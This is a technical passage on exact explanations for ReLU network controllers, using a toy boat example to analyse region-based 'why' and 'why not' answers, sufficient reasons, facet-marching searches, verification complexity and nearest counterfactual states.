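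The linear programs take longer. This controller has 128 neuron inequalities and two winning inequalities, so it needs 130 linear programs, each with four variables and 129 inequalities. Doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles both the number of programs and the size of each. *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022) gives the running time as m · LP(d, m), where LP(d, m) is the time to solve one linear program with d variables and m inequalities. The O(n) estimate is based on treating each linear program as a single step.

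Kenneth Clarkson published a better method in 1994. It keeps a list of the inequalities it has already found to be necessary and tests each new one against only that list. If the list implies the new inequality, the inequality is redundant. If not, the linear program returns a point that violates it, and the method draws a line from inside the region towards that point. The inequality whose boundary the line crosses first is necessary, so the method adds it to the list. Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák (2014), in *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection*, note that the method solves as many linear programs as before, but none has more inequalities than the final list. They also note that it needs a starting point inside the region, which normally takes extra work to find, but here the state being explained can usually be that point.

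Since a region with four inputs has on average at most eight sides, most of the 130 linear programs would then be very small. For a fixed number of inputs and a typical region, the time for this stage would grow about in proportion to n, so O(n) is a fair estimate for a better algorithm. Vincent and Schwager use another shortcut. They first compute the smallest box around the region, and any inequality that holds strictly throughout the box is redundant and needs no linear program of its own. They report that this can find as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities.

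Woods and colleagues also say that the linear programs are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel. However, testing the inequalities independently can give a wrong explanation if the list contains duplicates. Suppose the boat had a fourth neuron, max(0, 2x₁ − 2), with no influence on any score. At (0.9, 0.9) it would add 2x₁ ≤ 2, which is equivalent to x₁ ≤ 1. If the program tests every inequality against the full list, it will find each of these two redundant because of the other. Deleting both would leave x₂ ≤ 1 as the whole explanation, which is false because at (3, 0.5) the waves are below one metre and the boat slows down. Vincent and Schwager therefore call it critical to remove duplicates first.

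Regions with no thickness in some direction cause a similar problem, because deleting one redundant inequality can make another necessary. Such regions should be rare in trained networks. Liu and colleagues point out that the smallest list is unique for any other region, so two correct programs will return the same list.

### Testing the claim of exactness

The argument that the boat's answer is exact has three premises:

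1. The states that satisfy the answer are the states with pattern 000.
2. In those states, the scores are the affine functions that the method has computed, and KEEP has the highest.
3. The boat carries out the action with the highest score.

If all three hold, the boat keeps its speed in every state with x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1.

The first premise is true for the boat by arithmetic. In a larger network it depends on software that solves linear programs only to within a tolerance, so the software can delete an inequality that is barely needed. The answer then covers a sliver of states outside the region. This is usually harmless if the deleted inequality belongs to a neuron, because the scores are continuous and hardly change across the sliver. But if it is a winning inequality, the chosen action is nearly tied with another along that border, and the network takes that other action in the sliver.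 A cautious programmer would delete an inequality only if it is redundant by a clear margin, which might make the answer slightly too long but would keep it true.

The second premise holds for exact arithmetic, which real controllers don't use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the order of additions can change the result. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. They prove that a guarantee that is sound for the network in exact arithmetic need not hold for the deployed network. The order of additions can also vary with hardware and software scheduling, so according to *TAO* (2025) a deployed network may not give the same output every time.

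Ordinary rounding errors can change the action only where two scores are almost equal. In region 000 KEEP leads by a full point, so the boat's answer is safe from these errors, but in region 100 the lead shrinks to zero as x₁ approaches 2. One more linear program per rival action would give the smallest lead anywhere in the answer, which would be worth reporting with the inequalities.

At x₁ = 2 in calm water, KEEP and SLOW tie, and the third premise does not determine an action. The strict inequality x₁ < 2 excludes this state, but linear programs work with ≤, so a program that prints its working list unchanged will include it. Rocha Filho and colleagues tighten every limit by a small amount ε so that the answer excludes ties.

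The third premise can also fail because of the software around the network. Suppose the boat rounds its wave measurements to the nearest half metre before the network receives them. A 1.2-metre wave then reaches the network as 1.0 and satisfies the answer's limit of "at most 1", although the owner would expect it not to. If the software scales the inputs, someone has to convert the limits back to metres before the owner sees them, which is easy if the scaling is linear. An override that stops the boat whenever a collision alarm sounds is a more serious problem, because the boat could stop in a state where the explanation correctly gives KEEP as the network's choice. The explanation is exact for the boat only if it covers everything between the sensors and the engine.

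Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, object to region-based explanations on other grounds. In their example, two groups of neurons contribute −x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ + 4 to the output, and for the input they examine, the groups taken separately would give opposite classes. The region's function is their sum plus 1, or −2x₁ + 5, because the x₂ terms cancel. They consider such explanations inconsistent and build linear models from selected groups of neurons instead. But x₂ has no effect on the output in that region, so the region's function correctly describes what the network does. A model of one group may show more clearly how the network computed its output, but it can't guarantee the action.

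### Sufficient, but not necessary

The two inequalities are sufficient but not necessary for keeping speed. They guarantee it, but the boat also keeps its speed in many states that break them. At (1.5, 0.9), for example, neuron h₁ is on and the state is in a different region, but the boat still keeps its speed because KEEP scores 1 and SLOW only 0.5. The owner who hears "because the closing speed is at most 1" will probably conclude, wrongly, that the boat would have slowed down at 1.5.

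The boat keeps its speed in an area of 3.5 on the chart of states, and the York explanation covers an area of 1, or 29% of that. The rest of the KEEP area is divided among regions 100, 010 and 110, each with its own explanation. Yet three inequalities, one more than the York explanation uses, describe the whole KEEP area: x₁ < 2, x₂ < 2 and x₁ + x₂ < 3. The York method doesn't find them because it stops at the edge of the region.

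This also means the explanation can change abruptly while the action stays the same, as it does when the closing speed rises from 0.9 to 1.1. To a user, the new explanation will look as if something has happened. Chu and colleagues saw it as an advantage that all inputs in a region get the same explanation. In their tests on pictures of clothing, about half the pictures had the same explanation as the most similar other picture. Most of the rest were separated from that picture by a region border.

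### Three meanings of "minimal"

Woods and colleagues call their answer minimal because it has no redundant inequality. "Minimal" also commonly means that an explanation uses the fewest state variables, or that it places the weakest possible conditions on the state and so covers the largest set of states, but their method doesn't provide either of these.

Research on formal explanation has mostly worked on the number of variables. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define the central ideas for classifiers, and they carry over directly to a policy π. Let x be the actual state, a = π(x) the action, and S a set of state variables. S is sufficient if

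π(z) = a for every possible state z that agrees with x on all the variables in S.

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any variable leaves it. A contrastive explanation looks at the same question from the other side. It is a smallest set C of variables that could change the action on their own, so that

π(z) ≠ a for at least one possible state z that agrees with x on all the variables outside C.

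Here too, "smallest" means that no variable can leave the set.

At (0.9, 0.9), holding x₁ at 0.9 does not guarantee that the boat keeps its speed, because the boat slows down if the waves reach three metres. Holding x₂ at 0.9 does not guarantee this either, because the boat slows down at a closing speed of 3. The only sufficient reason is therefore {x₁, x₂}, and the contrastive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂}.

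Sufficient reasons are the minimal "hitting sets" of the contrastive explanations, meaning the minimal sets that share at least one variable with every contrastive explanation. If a set shared no variable with some contrastive explanation, the variables in that explanation could still change the action, so the set wouldn't be sufficient. Conversely, if a set isn't sufficient, some change in the other variables alters the action, so a contrastive explanation lies entirely outside the set. Contrastive explanations are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. In the boat example, the contrastive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂}, so the only sufficient reason is {x₁, x₂}.

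Ignatiev and colleagues use a function of three variables that outputs 1 if x₃ is on, or if x₁ and x₂ are both on. When all three are on, {x₃} is a sufficient reason and so is {x₁, x₂}. Changing the output requires turning off x₃ and either x₁ or x₂, so the contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. *Slice and Explain* (2026) likewise notes that one input to a neural network can have several sufficient reasons, each drawing attention to something different. Sufficient reasons can also differ in size. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for the one with the fewest variables, which here would be {x₃}, but only for linear models, where an integer program can find it directly.

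An answer can include an unnecessary variable even if none of its inequalities is redundant. Suppose the boat only works in a bay where the waves never exceed 1.5 metres. At (0.9, 0.9), if the closing speed stays at 0.9, the waves can raise the score for SLOW to 0.5 at most. The wave height therefore can't change the action, so {x₁} is a sufficient reason. The York answer is still x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, and neither inequality is redundant because h₂ still switches on at one metre.

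Finding a sufficient reason takes far more computation in the worst case. The usual procedure starts with every variable held fixed, releases them one at a time, and after each release checks whether the action can change. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) points out that this check is NP-hard in general, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. When a variable is free to move across its whole range, neurons can switch on and off, and the solver has to consider combinations of them. The York method needs only linear programs because it fixes every neuron's bit in advance, which limits its answers to states inside the region.

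Some methods save time by calculating with rough bounds or a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons into a smaller network whose output ranges are guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs. In its example with three inputs, fixing two of them keeps one score between 12 and 28 and the winning score between 31 and 59 for any value of the third, so those two inputs are sufficient. Because the bounds are loose, the set found this way may include unnecessary inputs, so the method restores detail to the smaller network step by step until the set is minimal for the original. *FAME* (2026) also calculates with bounds, and its explanations are always sufficient but not always minimal for the network itself.

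### Provable explanations larger than a region

In the boat example, the sufficient reason for keeping speed is that x₁ and x₂ are both 0.9. This is true but almost useless, because it covers only that single state. Recent work therefore tries to make such explanations cover more states while still proving them.

Rocha Filho and colleagues replace each fixed value with a range. Their Onestep method takes the variables in turn and uses a solver to find the nearest value at which the action could change. If it starts with x₁ while x₂ is still 0.9, the boat's action changes at x₁ = 2, so x₁ may be anything below 2. With x₁ free in that range, x₂ can be at most 1. Starting with x₂ instead allows x₂ below 2 and x₁ up to 1, so the variable widened first gets the larger range. Twostep reduces this effect by first widening every range only part of the way, for example half, and then going through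 the variables again. The table compares the results at (0.9, 0.9), ignoring ε.

| Explanation | Conditions | Area | Share of KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| York answer | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | 1 | 29% |
| Onestep, x₁ first | x₁ < 2, x₂ ≤ 1 | 2 | 57% |
| Twostep, half way | x₁ < 1.775, x₂ < 1.225 | 2.17 | 62% |
| Largest possible pair of ranges | x₁ < 1.5, x₂ < 1.5 | 2.25 | 64% |
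| All KEEP states | x₁ < 2, x₂ < 2, x₁ + x₂ < 3 | 3.5 | 100% |

On 12 data sets, Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.6% more cases than Onestep's and took 55.65% more time to compute. But separate ranges, however well chosen, can't express a condition such as x₁ + x₂ < 3, so they reach at most 64% here.

In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) allow conditions that combine variables. They write the network, the actual input and the statement "the output is some other class" as logical formulas, and a solver proves that the three cannot all be true. From the proof, the solver extracts a Craig interpolant, a condition that the actual input satisfies and that still contradicts the other two formulas. Every input that meets this condition must therefore get the same class as the actual input.

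For a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 inputs, this took one call to the solver and 0.04 seconds per patient. Finding a sufficient reason and widening it into ranges took about 40 calls and half a second. The interpolants had 51 inequalities on average, against 9.3 for the ranges. The network has 50 hidden neurons and two classes, so a York list would also have 51 inequalities before redundant ones are removed. The lengths also match for a handwritten-digit network with 200 hidden neurons and ten classes, where the interpolants had 209 inequalities. This suggests that the interpolants may often describe something close to the input's own linear region, although Labbaf and colleagues don't make that comparison.

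Labbaf and colleagues then shorten the list by deleting an inequality if the class stays the same without it, whereas Woods and colleagues delete one if the region stays the same. One variant of Labbaf and colleagues' method cut the 51 inequalities to 3.8 on average, but increased the time per patient from 0.04 to 16.8 seconds. On their two larger networks, the full procedure exceeded its two-hour limit.

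The same rule would improve the York answer at (1.5, 0.5). Dropping the condition x₁ ≥ 1 leaves x₁ < 2 and x₂ ≤ 1, which is shorter, covers twice the area and still guarantees that the boat keeps its speed. A linear program confined to region 100 cannot justify dropping the condition, because that depends on what the network does in region 000. The extra check is probably feasible for controllers with a few dozen neurons, and it would remove conditions that do not affect the action.

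## Answering "why not another action?"

The boat keeps its speed at (0.9, 0.9), and its owner may want to know why it didn't slow down. This is a why-not question with SLOW as the target action. A good answer gives the conditions that separate the boat's actual state from states in which it would slow down. To answer a why question, the program only has to examine the region that contains the actual state. For a why-not question, it may have to search other regions too, because the policy may not select the target action anywhere in that one.

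### The York search

Woods and colleagues start with the inequalities that define the current region. For each action other than the target, they add an inequality requiring the target action to have a higher score. A linear program then checks whether any state satisfies all of these inequalities. If one does, the answer is that the actual action has a higher score than the target action.

At (1.5, 0.5), for example, the pattern is 100, KEEP scores 1 and SLOW scores x₁ − 1. SLOW wins in the part of the region where x₁ is above 2, so the search ends at once. The answer to "why not SLOW?" is that SLOW's score, x₁ − 1, is below KEEP's score of 1, which means the closing speed is below 2. This is a good answer because, within the region, the boat starts to slow down exactly where the condition fails.

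The printed formula for the comparison needs a correction. It reads

(w_c − w_c′)ᵀ diag(s) x + (b_c − b_c′) > 0

where c is the actual action, c′ is the target action, w and b are the weights and constants of their scores, and s is the pattern. The formula leaves out the weights of the hidden layer, so for the boat it would multiply three weights by two inputs. The region's own linear functions, which the program needs anyway, give the right comparison.

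Comparing only two actions can also mislead. Suppose that in some region KEEP scored 1, SLOW scored x₁ and STOP scored 2x₁ − 2, where x₁ is the closing speed. At a closing speed of 0.5 the boat would keep its speed, and the answer to "why not STOP?" would be that x₁ is below 1.5, where KEEP scores higher than STOP. But at 1.7 the boat would slow down, because SLOW scores higher than both. It would stop only above 2, where STOP scores higher than SLOW.

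If the target action can't win in the current region, the program tries other activation patterns in order of increasing Hamming distance from the current one, which is the number of bits that differ. For each pattern, it writes out the inequalities, adds the ones that make the target action win, and runs the same check. It stops at the first success and returns the inequalities of the neurons whose bits differ.

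### Why not SLOW?

At (0.9, 0.9) the pattern is 000, where SLOW scores 0 and KEEP scores 1, so the program flips one bit to look for a pattern where SLOW can win. In pattern 100, SLOW scores x₁ − 1 and wins when x₁ is above 2. In pattern 010, it wins when x₂ is above 2. No input produces pattern 001. Patterns 100 and 010 are both one flip away, so the program returns whichever it tests first. If that is 100, the owner hears that the boat didn't slow down because the closing speed was at most 1, and if it is 010, because the waves were at most one metre high.

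The order of the neurons in a network is arbitrary. An engineer could swap h₁ and h₂, along with their weights, and the boat would behave as before, but the explanation would change from speed to waves. Woods and colleagues recommend running the linear programs in parallel to save time. If the software then accepts the first one to succeed, the explanation could differ between two runs on the same state.

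Pattern distance also depends on how many neurons compute the same function. If two identical copies replace h₁, each with half its weight in the score for SLOW, every score stays the same. But raising the closing speed past 1 now flips two bits, while raising the waves past one metre still flips one. The explanation will therefore always be the waves, although nothing about the boat's behaviour favours them over the closing speed.

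Even with the order settled, the returned condition is too weak. A closing speed above 1 isn't enough to make the boat slow down, since the boat still keeps its speed in 40% of region 100. SLOW has the higher score only when x₁ is above 2, but this inequality comes from comparing the scores, not from a neuron, so the algorithm uses it in the check and leaves it out of the answer. The returned constraints distinguish two regions, one of which contains both actions, although Woods and colleagues describe them as the minimum set that distinguishes the two outputs.

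### Why not STOP?

STOP is further away, at three flips, when both inputs are limited to the range from 0 to 4. No pattern at one flip allows it, because h₃ is off in 100 and 010, and 001 is empty. At two flips, h₃ is off in 110, so STOP scores 0 there. STOP beats SLOW in 101 only when closing speed is above 4, and in 011 only when waves are above 4, both of which are outside the range. In 111, the only pattern at three flips, the boat stops when x₁ + x₂ is above 5.

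The algorithm would then return three inequalities to the owner: x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Reversing all three still does not guarantee STOP. At (2.2, 2.2), the sum is 4.4 and all three neurons are on, but SLOW scores 2.4 and STOP only 1.2.

The printed algorithm has no limits on the inputs, so it would end its search earlier, at two flips with pattern 101. It would find a state such as a closing speed of 5 in one-metre waves, and report that x₁ was at most 1 and x₁ + x₂ at most 4. (With a different search order, it would find pattern 011 and waves of 5 metres.) The answer describes a region in which this boat can never stop, because its closing speed never exceeds 4.

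Adding the limits to the linear program solves this problem but reveals another. At the corner (4, 1) SLOW and STOP both score 3. A linear program doesn't exclude ties, so it would accept this one as a win for STOP and again end the search at 101. The printed check, which says only "maximize x", doesn't help, because a state consists of several numbers and has no single maximum. A better check maximises the target action's lead, t, subject to

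score of target − score of j ≥ t, for every other action j

together with the region's inequalities and the input limits. The target action can win only if the largest possible t is positive. In region 101 it is exactly 0, so the search would correctly continue to 111.

### Crossing facets instead of flipping bits

Woods and colleagues say that flipping any bit of a pattern gives an adjacent region, and they cite Vincent and Schwager for the search. The claim is false, since the boat's pattern 001 is empty. Vincent and Schwager's own procedure, Reachable Polyhedral Marching, avoids the mistake. It removes the redundant inequalities from the current region, so that each remaining one corresponds to a facet, and crosses only those facets. It adds each new region to a list of regions to visit and records those it has finished. From 000 the boat's search would go to 100 and 010, then to 110,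 101 and 011, and finally to 111, without ever testing 001.

In a deeper network, the procedure also has to work out the pattern on the far side of a facet. Vincent and Schwager call flipping only the neuron that defines the facet "incomplete", because other neurons may switch there too. Suppose the boat had a second-layer neuron g = max(0, h₁). Its weighted sum is 0 in region 000 and x₁ − 1 on the other side of the line x₁ = 1, so crossing the line switches on both h₁ and g. A program that flipped only h₁ would require x₁ to be above 1 and g to be off, which is impossible.

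Their theorem on neighbouring patterns covers such cases. It uses a standard form for each neuron's inequality, so that two inequalities describing the same half-space look identical.

- If a neuron's inequality is neither the facet's inequality nor the empty statement 0 ≤ 0, its bit stays the same.
- Otherwise, its inequality in the new region must be either the reverse of the facet's inequality or 0 ≤ 0, and the program sets its bit accordingly.

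The proof relies on continuity. In the middle of the facet, the inequality of any neuron in the first group holds strictly, so it still holds a short distance beyond the facet. For a neuron in the second group, the weighted sum is zero all along the facet. Because the sum is continuous, the linear function that gives it on the far side is also zero on the facet, so this function either has the same hyperplane as its boundary or is zero everywhere. The program works through the layers in order because each layer's inequalities depend on the bits of earlier layers.

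For almost all weights, only one bit changes at a facet. Several bits change when neurons are copies of each other or when a bias is exactly zero, as with g. The theorem also covers the duplicated h₁, because the marching procedure flips both copies at once and counts one crossing.

In deep networks, the bit count also misses repeated crossings of a neuron's bent boundary, and the York answer then omits that neuron. For example, a controller might have one input x between −5 and 5, first-layer neurons p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, 10 − x), and a second-layer neuron g = max(0, 2p + q − 11). Neuron q is always on. When x is negative, the sum in g is −x − 1, so g is on below −1. When x is positive, the sum is x − 1, so g is on above 1. The patterns at x = −2 and x = 3 therefore differ only in the bit for p, although a path between these points crosses three boundaries. If the controller chooses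 the target action only when x is above 2, the York answer at −2 will be that x is not above 0. It won't mention g because g's bit is the same at both points, even though the condition for g to be on has changed from x < −1 to x > 1.

### The cost of each search

A controller with 300 hidden neurons has 300 activation patterns at a distance of one flip, 44,850 at two and 4,455,100 at three. Checking each pattern requires solving a linear program. At a millisecond per program, the first three distances would take 75 minutes, and the fourth, with 331 million patterns, would take nearly four days.

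Most of these patterns are empty. With five inputs, a region has on average at most ten neighbours, so about ten regions lie one crossing away, at most about 90 lie two away and about 810 lie three away. Finding a region's facets takes up to 300 linear programs, so at one crossing the marching procedure needs no fewer programs than flipping bits. But at two crossings it needs the facets of only ten more regions, which takes up to 3,000 programs, and at three crossings it needs the facets of another 90, which takes up to 27,000. Searching up to three crossings would take about half a minute at the same speed. These figures are rough, and a region with unusually many neighbours would raise them.

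Marching needs more memory because it has to record which regions it has visited. Woods and colleagues say their method uses constant memory, and bit-flipping does come close to that. Vincent and Schwager store only the pattern of each visited region, which is 300 bits for 300 neurons, so a million regions would take less than 40 megabytes.

The order in which the search visits regions also matters. The published marching procedure takes the "next" region off its list without specifying which one that is. Any order works for verification, because a single unsafe state is enough to disprove safety. A search for an explanation should take the oldest entry first, so that it examines every region one boundary crossing away before any region two crossings away. If it took the newest first, it could move far from the starting region and return a remote region when a neighbour would have qualified.

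For a controller with few inputs, a program could instead list every region once, before anyone asks a question. Berzins (2023) does this using corners and edges in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*. For the boat, the program would start with the four corners of the square of possible states. The weighted sum of h₁ is −1 at (0, 0) and 3 at (4, 0), so the neuron's boundary crosses the edge between them, and interpolation places the crossing at (1, 0). The boundary crosses the opposite edge at (1, 4), and joining the two points cuts the square in two. The program would repeat this for every neuron.

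On a graphics processor, the method handles millions of corners and edges in seconds. Listing all the regions is feasible for a controller with two or three inputs, although Woods and colleagues call it generally infeasible even for small networks. Berzins considers the method impractical above eight inputs.

### The worst case

Whether a target action wins in any state is a verification question. If the network had no ReLUs, one linear program would answer it, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. With ReLUs the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time, as with sufficient reasons. Checking a given state takes only one run of the network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out flaws in earlier proofs of NP-completeness and shows that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer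 and one output.

A construction in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows where the difficulty comes from. For an input x between 0 and 1, the sum

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½)

is at most ½, and it equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. If a network adds up these sums for n inputs and the question requires a total of n/2, every input has to be 0 or 1. The inputs then act as true-or-false variables, and other neurons can check the rules of a logic puzzle. Finding a suitable state means solving the puzzle, and logic puzzles of this kind are the classic NP-complete problem.

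Proving that no such state exists remains hard even when the range of states is narrowed. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), this is true for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any set of inputs with nonzero volume, however small.

Woods and colleagues give the worst case as O(2ⁿ) for n neurons and equate it with listing all the regions. Flipping bits can take that long because it also tests activation patterns that match no region, but a controller with few inputs has far fewer regions than patterns.

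In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that the number of regions grows no faster than n^(kd) for a network with d inputs, k hidden layers and at most n neurons in each layer. They also prove that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method for these verification problems in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. If the conjecture is true, no method is fast on every controller, though a better search can still be much faster than listing the regions on most of them.

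Woods and colleagues expect their search to end quickly in practice, because it can stop at the first suitable region. This is plausible for an action the controller takes often. They also suggest that parallel computing partly overcomes the exponential growth, but if the work doubles with each neuron, a thousand processors can handle only about ten more neurons in the same time.

The printed algorithm never ends if the target action is unreachable, because its loop begins with "while true" and exits only when it finds that action. Suppose the boat works in a bay where neither input exceeds 2.4. The sum is then at most 4.8, so the boat never stops. With these limits in the linear program, the algorithm would test all eight patterns, then look for patterns that differ in four bits. It would find none, since each pattern has only three bits, and would continue with five. It would never tell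 the owner that the boat doesn't stop in this bay, which may be the most important thing to know about the controller.

### Times on collision-avoidance networks

Vincent and Schwager measured how much longer a search takes when no suitable state exists. They used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue collision warnings for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs (distance, angles and speeds), 300 hidden neurons and five possible advisories, including "clear of conflict". Under a safety rule, a network must never give this advisory when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking the rule means searching a limited set of states for one where the network chooses the target action, "clear of conflict".

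The table gives the times in seconds for four of the networks. Face Lattice, Reluplex and Marabou are earlier verification tools, and every tool ran on a single processor core.

| Network | Does an unsafe state exist? | Marching | Face Lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | yes | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N₁,₈ | yes | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N₃,₈ | no | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
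| N₅,₆ | no | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

When an unsafe state existed, marching was at least 70 times faster than the other tools because it could stop at the first suitable region. When none existed, it had to examine every region in the limited set and took about twice as long as Face Lattice. These runs used a 2013 laptop, so they would be faster on current hardware.

The 0.01 seconds may understate the typical search time, since a search that short can have examined only a few regions. The unsafe states were probably close to the starting point, and a why-not search for a distant action would take longer. The 20 to 32 seconds are also low for a complete search, because the safety rule concerns only aircraft straight ahead. The paper's estimate of the number of patterns these networks can produce over the whole range of inputs is 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion. One of the paper's closed-loop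 networks had 93,298 regions, and listing them took 44 hours.

Newer tools usually avoid listing regions. They calculate rough bounds on the scores over a whole box of states, discard the box if the bounds rule out the target action, and otherwise split it and try again. In the boat example, if both inputs are at most 2, their sum is at most 4, so h₃ outputs 0 and STOP can't be chosen. This one calculation rules out STOP in parts of four regions. Woods and colleagues propose a similar approach as future work, in which groups of regions that can't contain the target action are identified.

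ACAS Xu is still a test case in the annual competition for such tools. In about a dozen of the queries listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tool proved in 1.4 to 2.9 seconds that no suitable state existed. These times can't be compared directly with those in the table because the hardware was different. They do suggest that an operator could get a "never" answer about a controller of this size within seconds, at least for a limited set of states.

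### What a repaired algorithm would return

Most of the faults are easy to fix with methods that already exist. A repaired algorithm would proceed as follows:

1. Add the limits on the inputs to every linear program, and never cross them.
2. Look for the target action in the current region by maximising its lead.
3. If the lead can't be positive, cross the facets of the region, oldest entry first, and repeat the check in each new region.
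4. When a region qualifies, finish checking all regions at the same number of crossings and keep every one that qualifies.
5. For each of them, return the inequalities that define the region and make the target action win, without the redundant ones.
6. If no regions remain to visit, report that the controller never takes the target action within the limits.

For "why not SLOW?" at (0.9, 0.9), this gives two answers. The boat would slow down if x₁ were above 2 and x₂ at most 1, or if x₂ were above 2 and x₁ at most 1, provided in both cases that x₁ + x₂ were at most 4. The program could show the owner the inequality that the actual state fails, here "closing speed above 2" or "waves above 2 metres", and list the others as conditions that must still hold. These conditions are needed because the boat would stop instead of slowing down at a closing speed of 3 in 3-metre waves.

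The repaired answer to "why not STOP?" is shorter than the original. Region 111 and the comparison of scores give four inequalities: x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1, x₁ + x₂ > 4 and x₁ + x₂ > 5. Since neither input can exceed 4, the last inequality implies the other three. The answer is that x₁ + x₂ would have to be above 5, which describes every state in which the boat stops. The printed algorithm would have returned the three redundant inequalities and omitted x₁ + x₂ > 5.

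The choice of the fewest crossings remains debatable because it can exclude closer states. The boat would also slow down at (1.6, 1.6), which is closer to (0.9, 0.9) than any state in the two answers for SLOW, but this state is excluded because its region is two crossings away.

The search also needs a time limit when the controller is large. If time runs out, the program can report that it found no suitable state within, say, four crossings, but this doesn't show that none exists. It could then pass the search to a verification tool. If the tool finds a suitable state, the program can confirm it by running the network once.

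A report that no such state exists is harder to confirm, and the tools make mistakes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of the thirteen tools as having given at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample. The competition has a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce a checkable proof that no such state exists.

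Rounding matters here too. Earlier competitions let a counterexample violate the input limits slightly, and Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the question. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample to respect the limits exactly. An explanation program should do the same, or it may show the owner a state that the boat can never reach. In region 101 of the boat example, STOP only ties with SLOW at a closing speed of 4, but it wins at 4.0001 in one-metre waves.

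## Finding the nearest state that would change the action

Flipped neurons and crossed boundaries measure how far apart two states are inside the network. An owner is more likely to care how far apart they are at sea. The nearest counterfactual is the possible state z that solves

minimise dist(z, x) subject to π(z) = a′

where x is the actual state, π the policy and a′ the target action. *STACHE* (2025) defines the same thing for policies trained by reinforcement learning, except that it accepts any action other than the actual one. It describes such states as tipping points, where the policy is most sensitive to a change.

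For "why not SLOW?" at (0.9, 0.9), the York search stops in a region one flip away. If the search tests the closing speed first, the closest SLOW state in that region is (2, 0.9). The state (1.5, 1.5) is two flips away but closer in a straight line. Both states are on the border where SLOW ties with KEEP.

| Measure of distance from (0.9, 0.9) | (2, 0.9) | (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons flipped | 1 | 2 |
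| State variables changed | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Largest single change | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The network does not determine which measure to use. The sum of absolute changes and the number of changed variables favour explanations that mention few variables, while the measures in the last two rows favour small changes to several variables at once. Several states can also tie for nearest under the same measure. For "why not STOP?", every state on the line from (1, 4) to (4, 1) has the same sum of absolute changes, 3.2.

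Units matter too, because the boat's distance adds metres per second to metres. If wave height were measured in feet, (1.5, 1.5) would be 2.06 away and (2, 0.9) would become the nearest SLOW state, although the boat would behave as before. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) divides each change by the range of its variable. This removes the units, but someone still has to choose the range. If the designer entered a wave range of 0 to 12 metres instead of 0 to 4, the nearest change would be a rise in wave height alone.

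Most of this research is about loans and similar decisions, where distance represents the effort a rejected applicant must make. That doesn't apply here, since nobody has to move the boat to (1.5, 1.5). For a controller, the distance is more useful as a measure of how close the decision was to changing, for instance compared with sensor error. For that purpose, it makes sense to divide the change in each variable by its typical measurement error.

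### Listing every region first

Inside one linear region the problem is easy, because the states where the policy chooses the target action form a convex polyhedron. One linear program finds the closest point by the sum of absolute changes, and one quadratic program finds it by straight-line distance. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) therefore attributes the difficulty for ReLU networks to the number of regions and how their pieces of boundary fit together.

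An even shorter formula gives a lower bound on the distance to the border between two actions within a region. If their scores differ by w·x + b in the region, the distance to the plane where they tie is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) states this as the distance to the part of the border inside the region, but that is only true if the closest point of the plane is also in the region. At (2.5, 1.2), where the boat slows down, the formula gives 0.49 as the distance to KEEP. The closest point of the plane is (2.15, 0.85), which is in another region, where the boat still slows down. The quadratic program correctly finds the nearest border state, (2, 1), at a distance of 0.54.

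*PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) lists all the regions. It builds the activation patterns one neuron at a time and drops a partial pattern as soon as no input can produce it. For example, if the first three neurons can't have the bits 011, it never tests 0110 or 0111. It then cuts each region along the borders between actions, so that every piece has a single action, and finds the closest point among all the pieces with the desired action.

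The boat's seven regions become 11 pieces, and the network chooses SLOW in six of them. The distances from (0.9, 0.9) to those six are 0.85, 1.10, 1.10, 1.56, 2.10 and 2.10, so the nearest SLOW state is (1.5, 1.5). Villani and colleagues prove that the method always finds the nearest point with a different class, by straight-line distance, if such a point exists. Woods and colleagues call these explanations "provably minimally complete", but the theorem concerns distance, not the number of conditions in an explanation.

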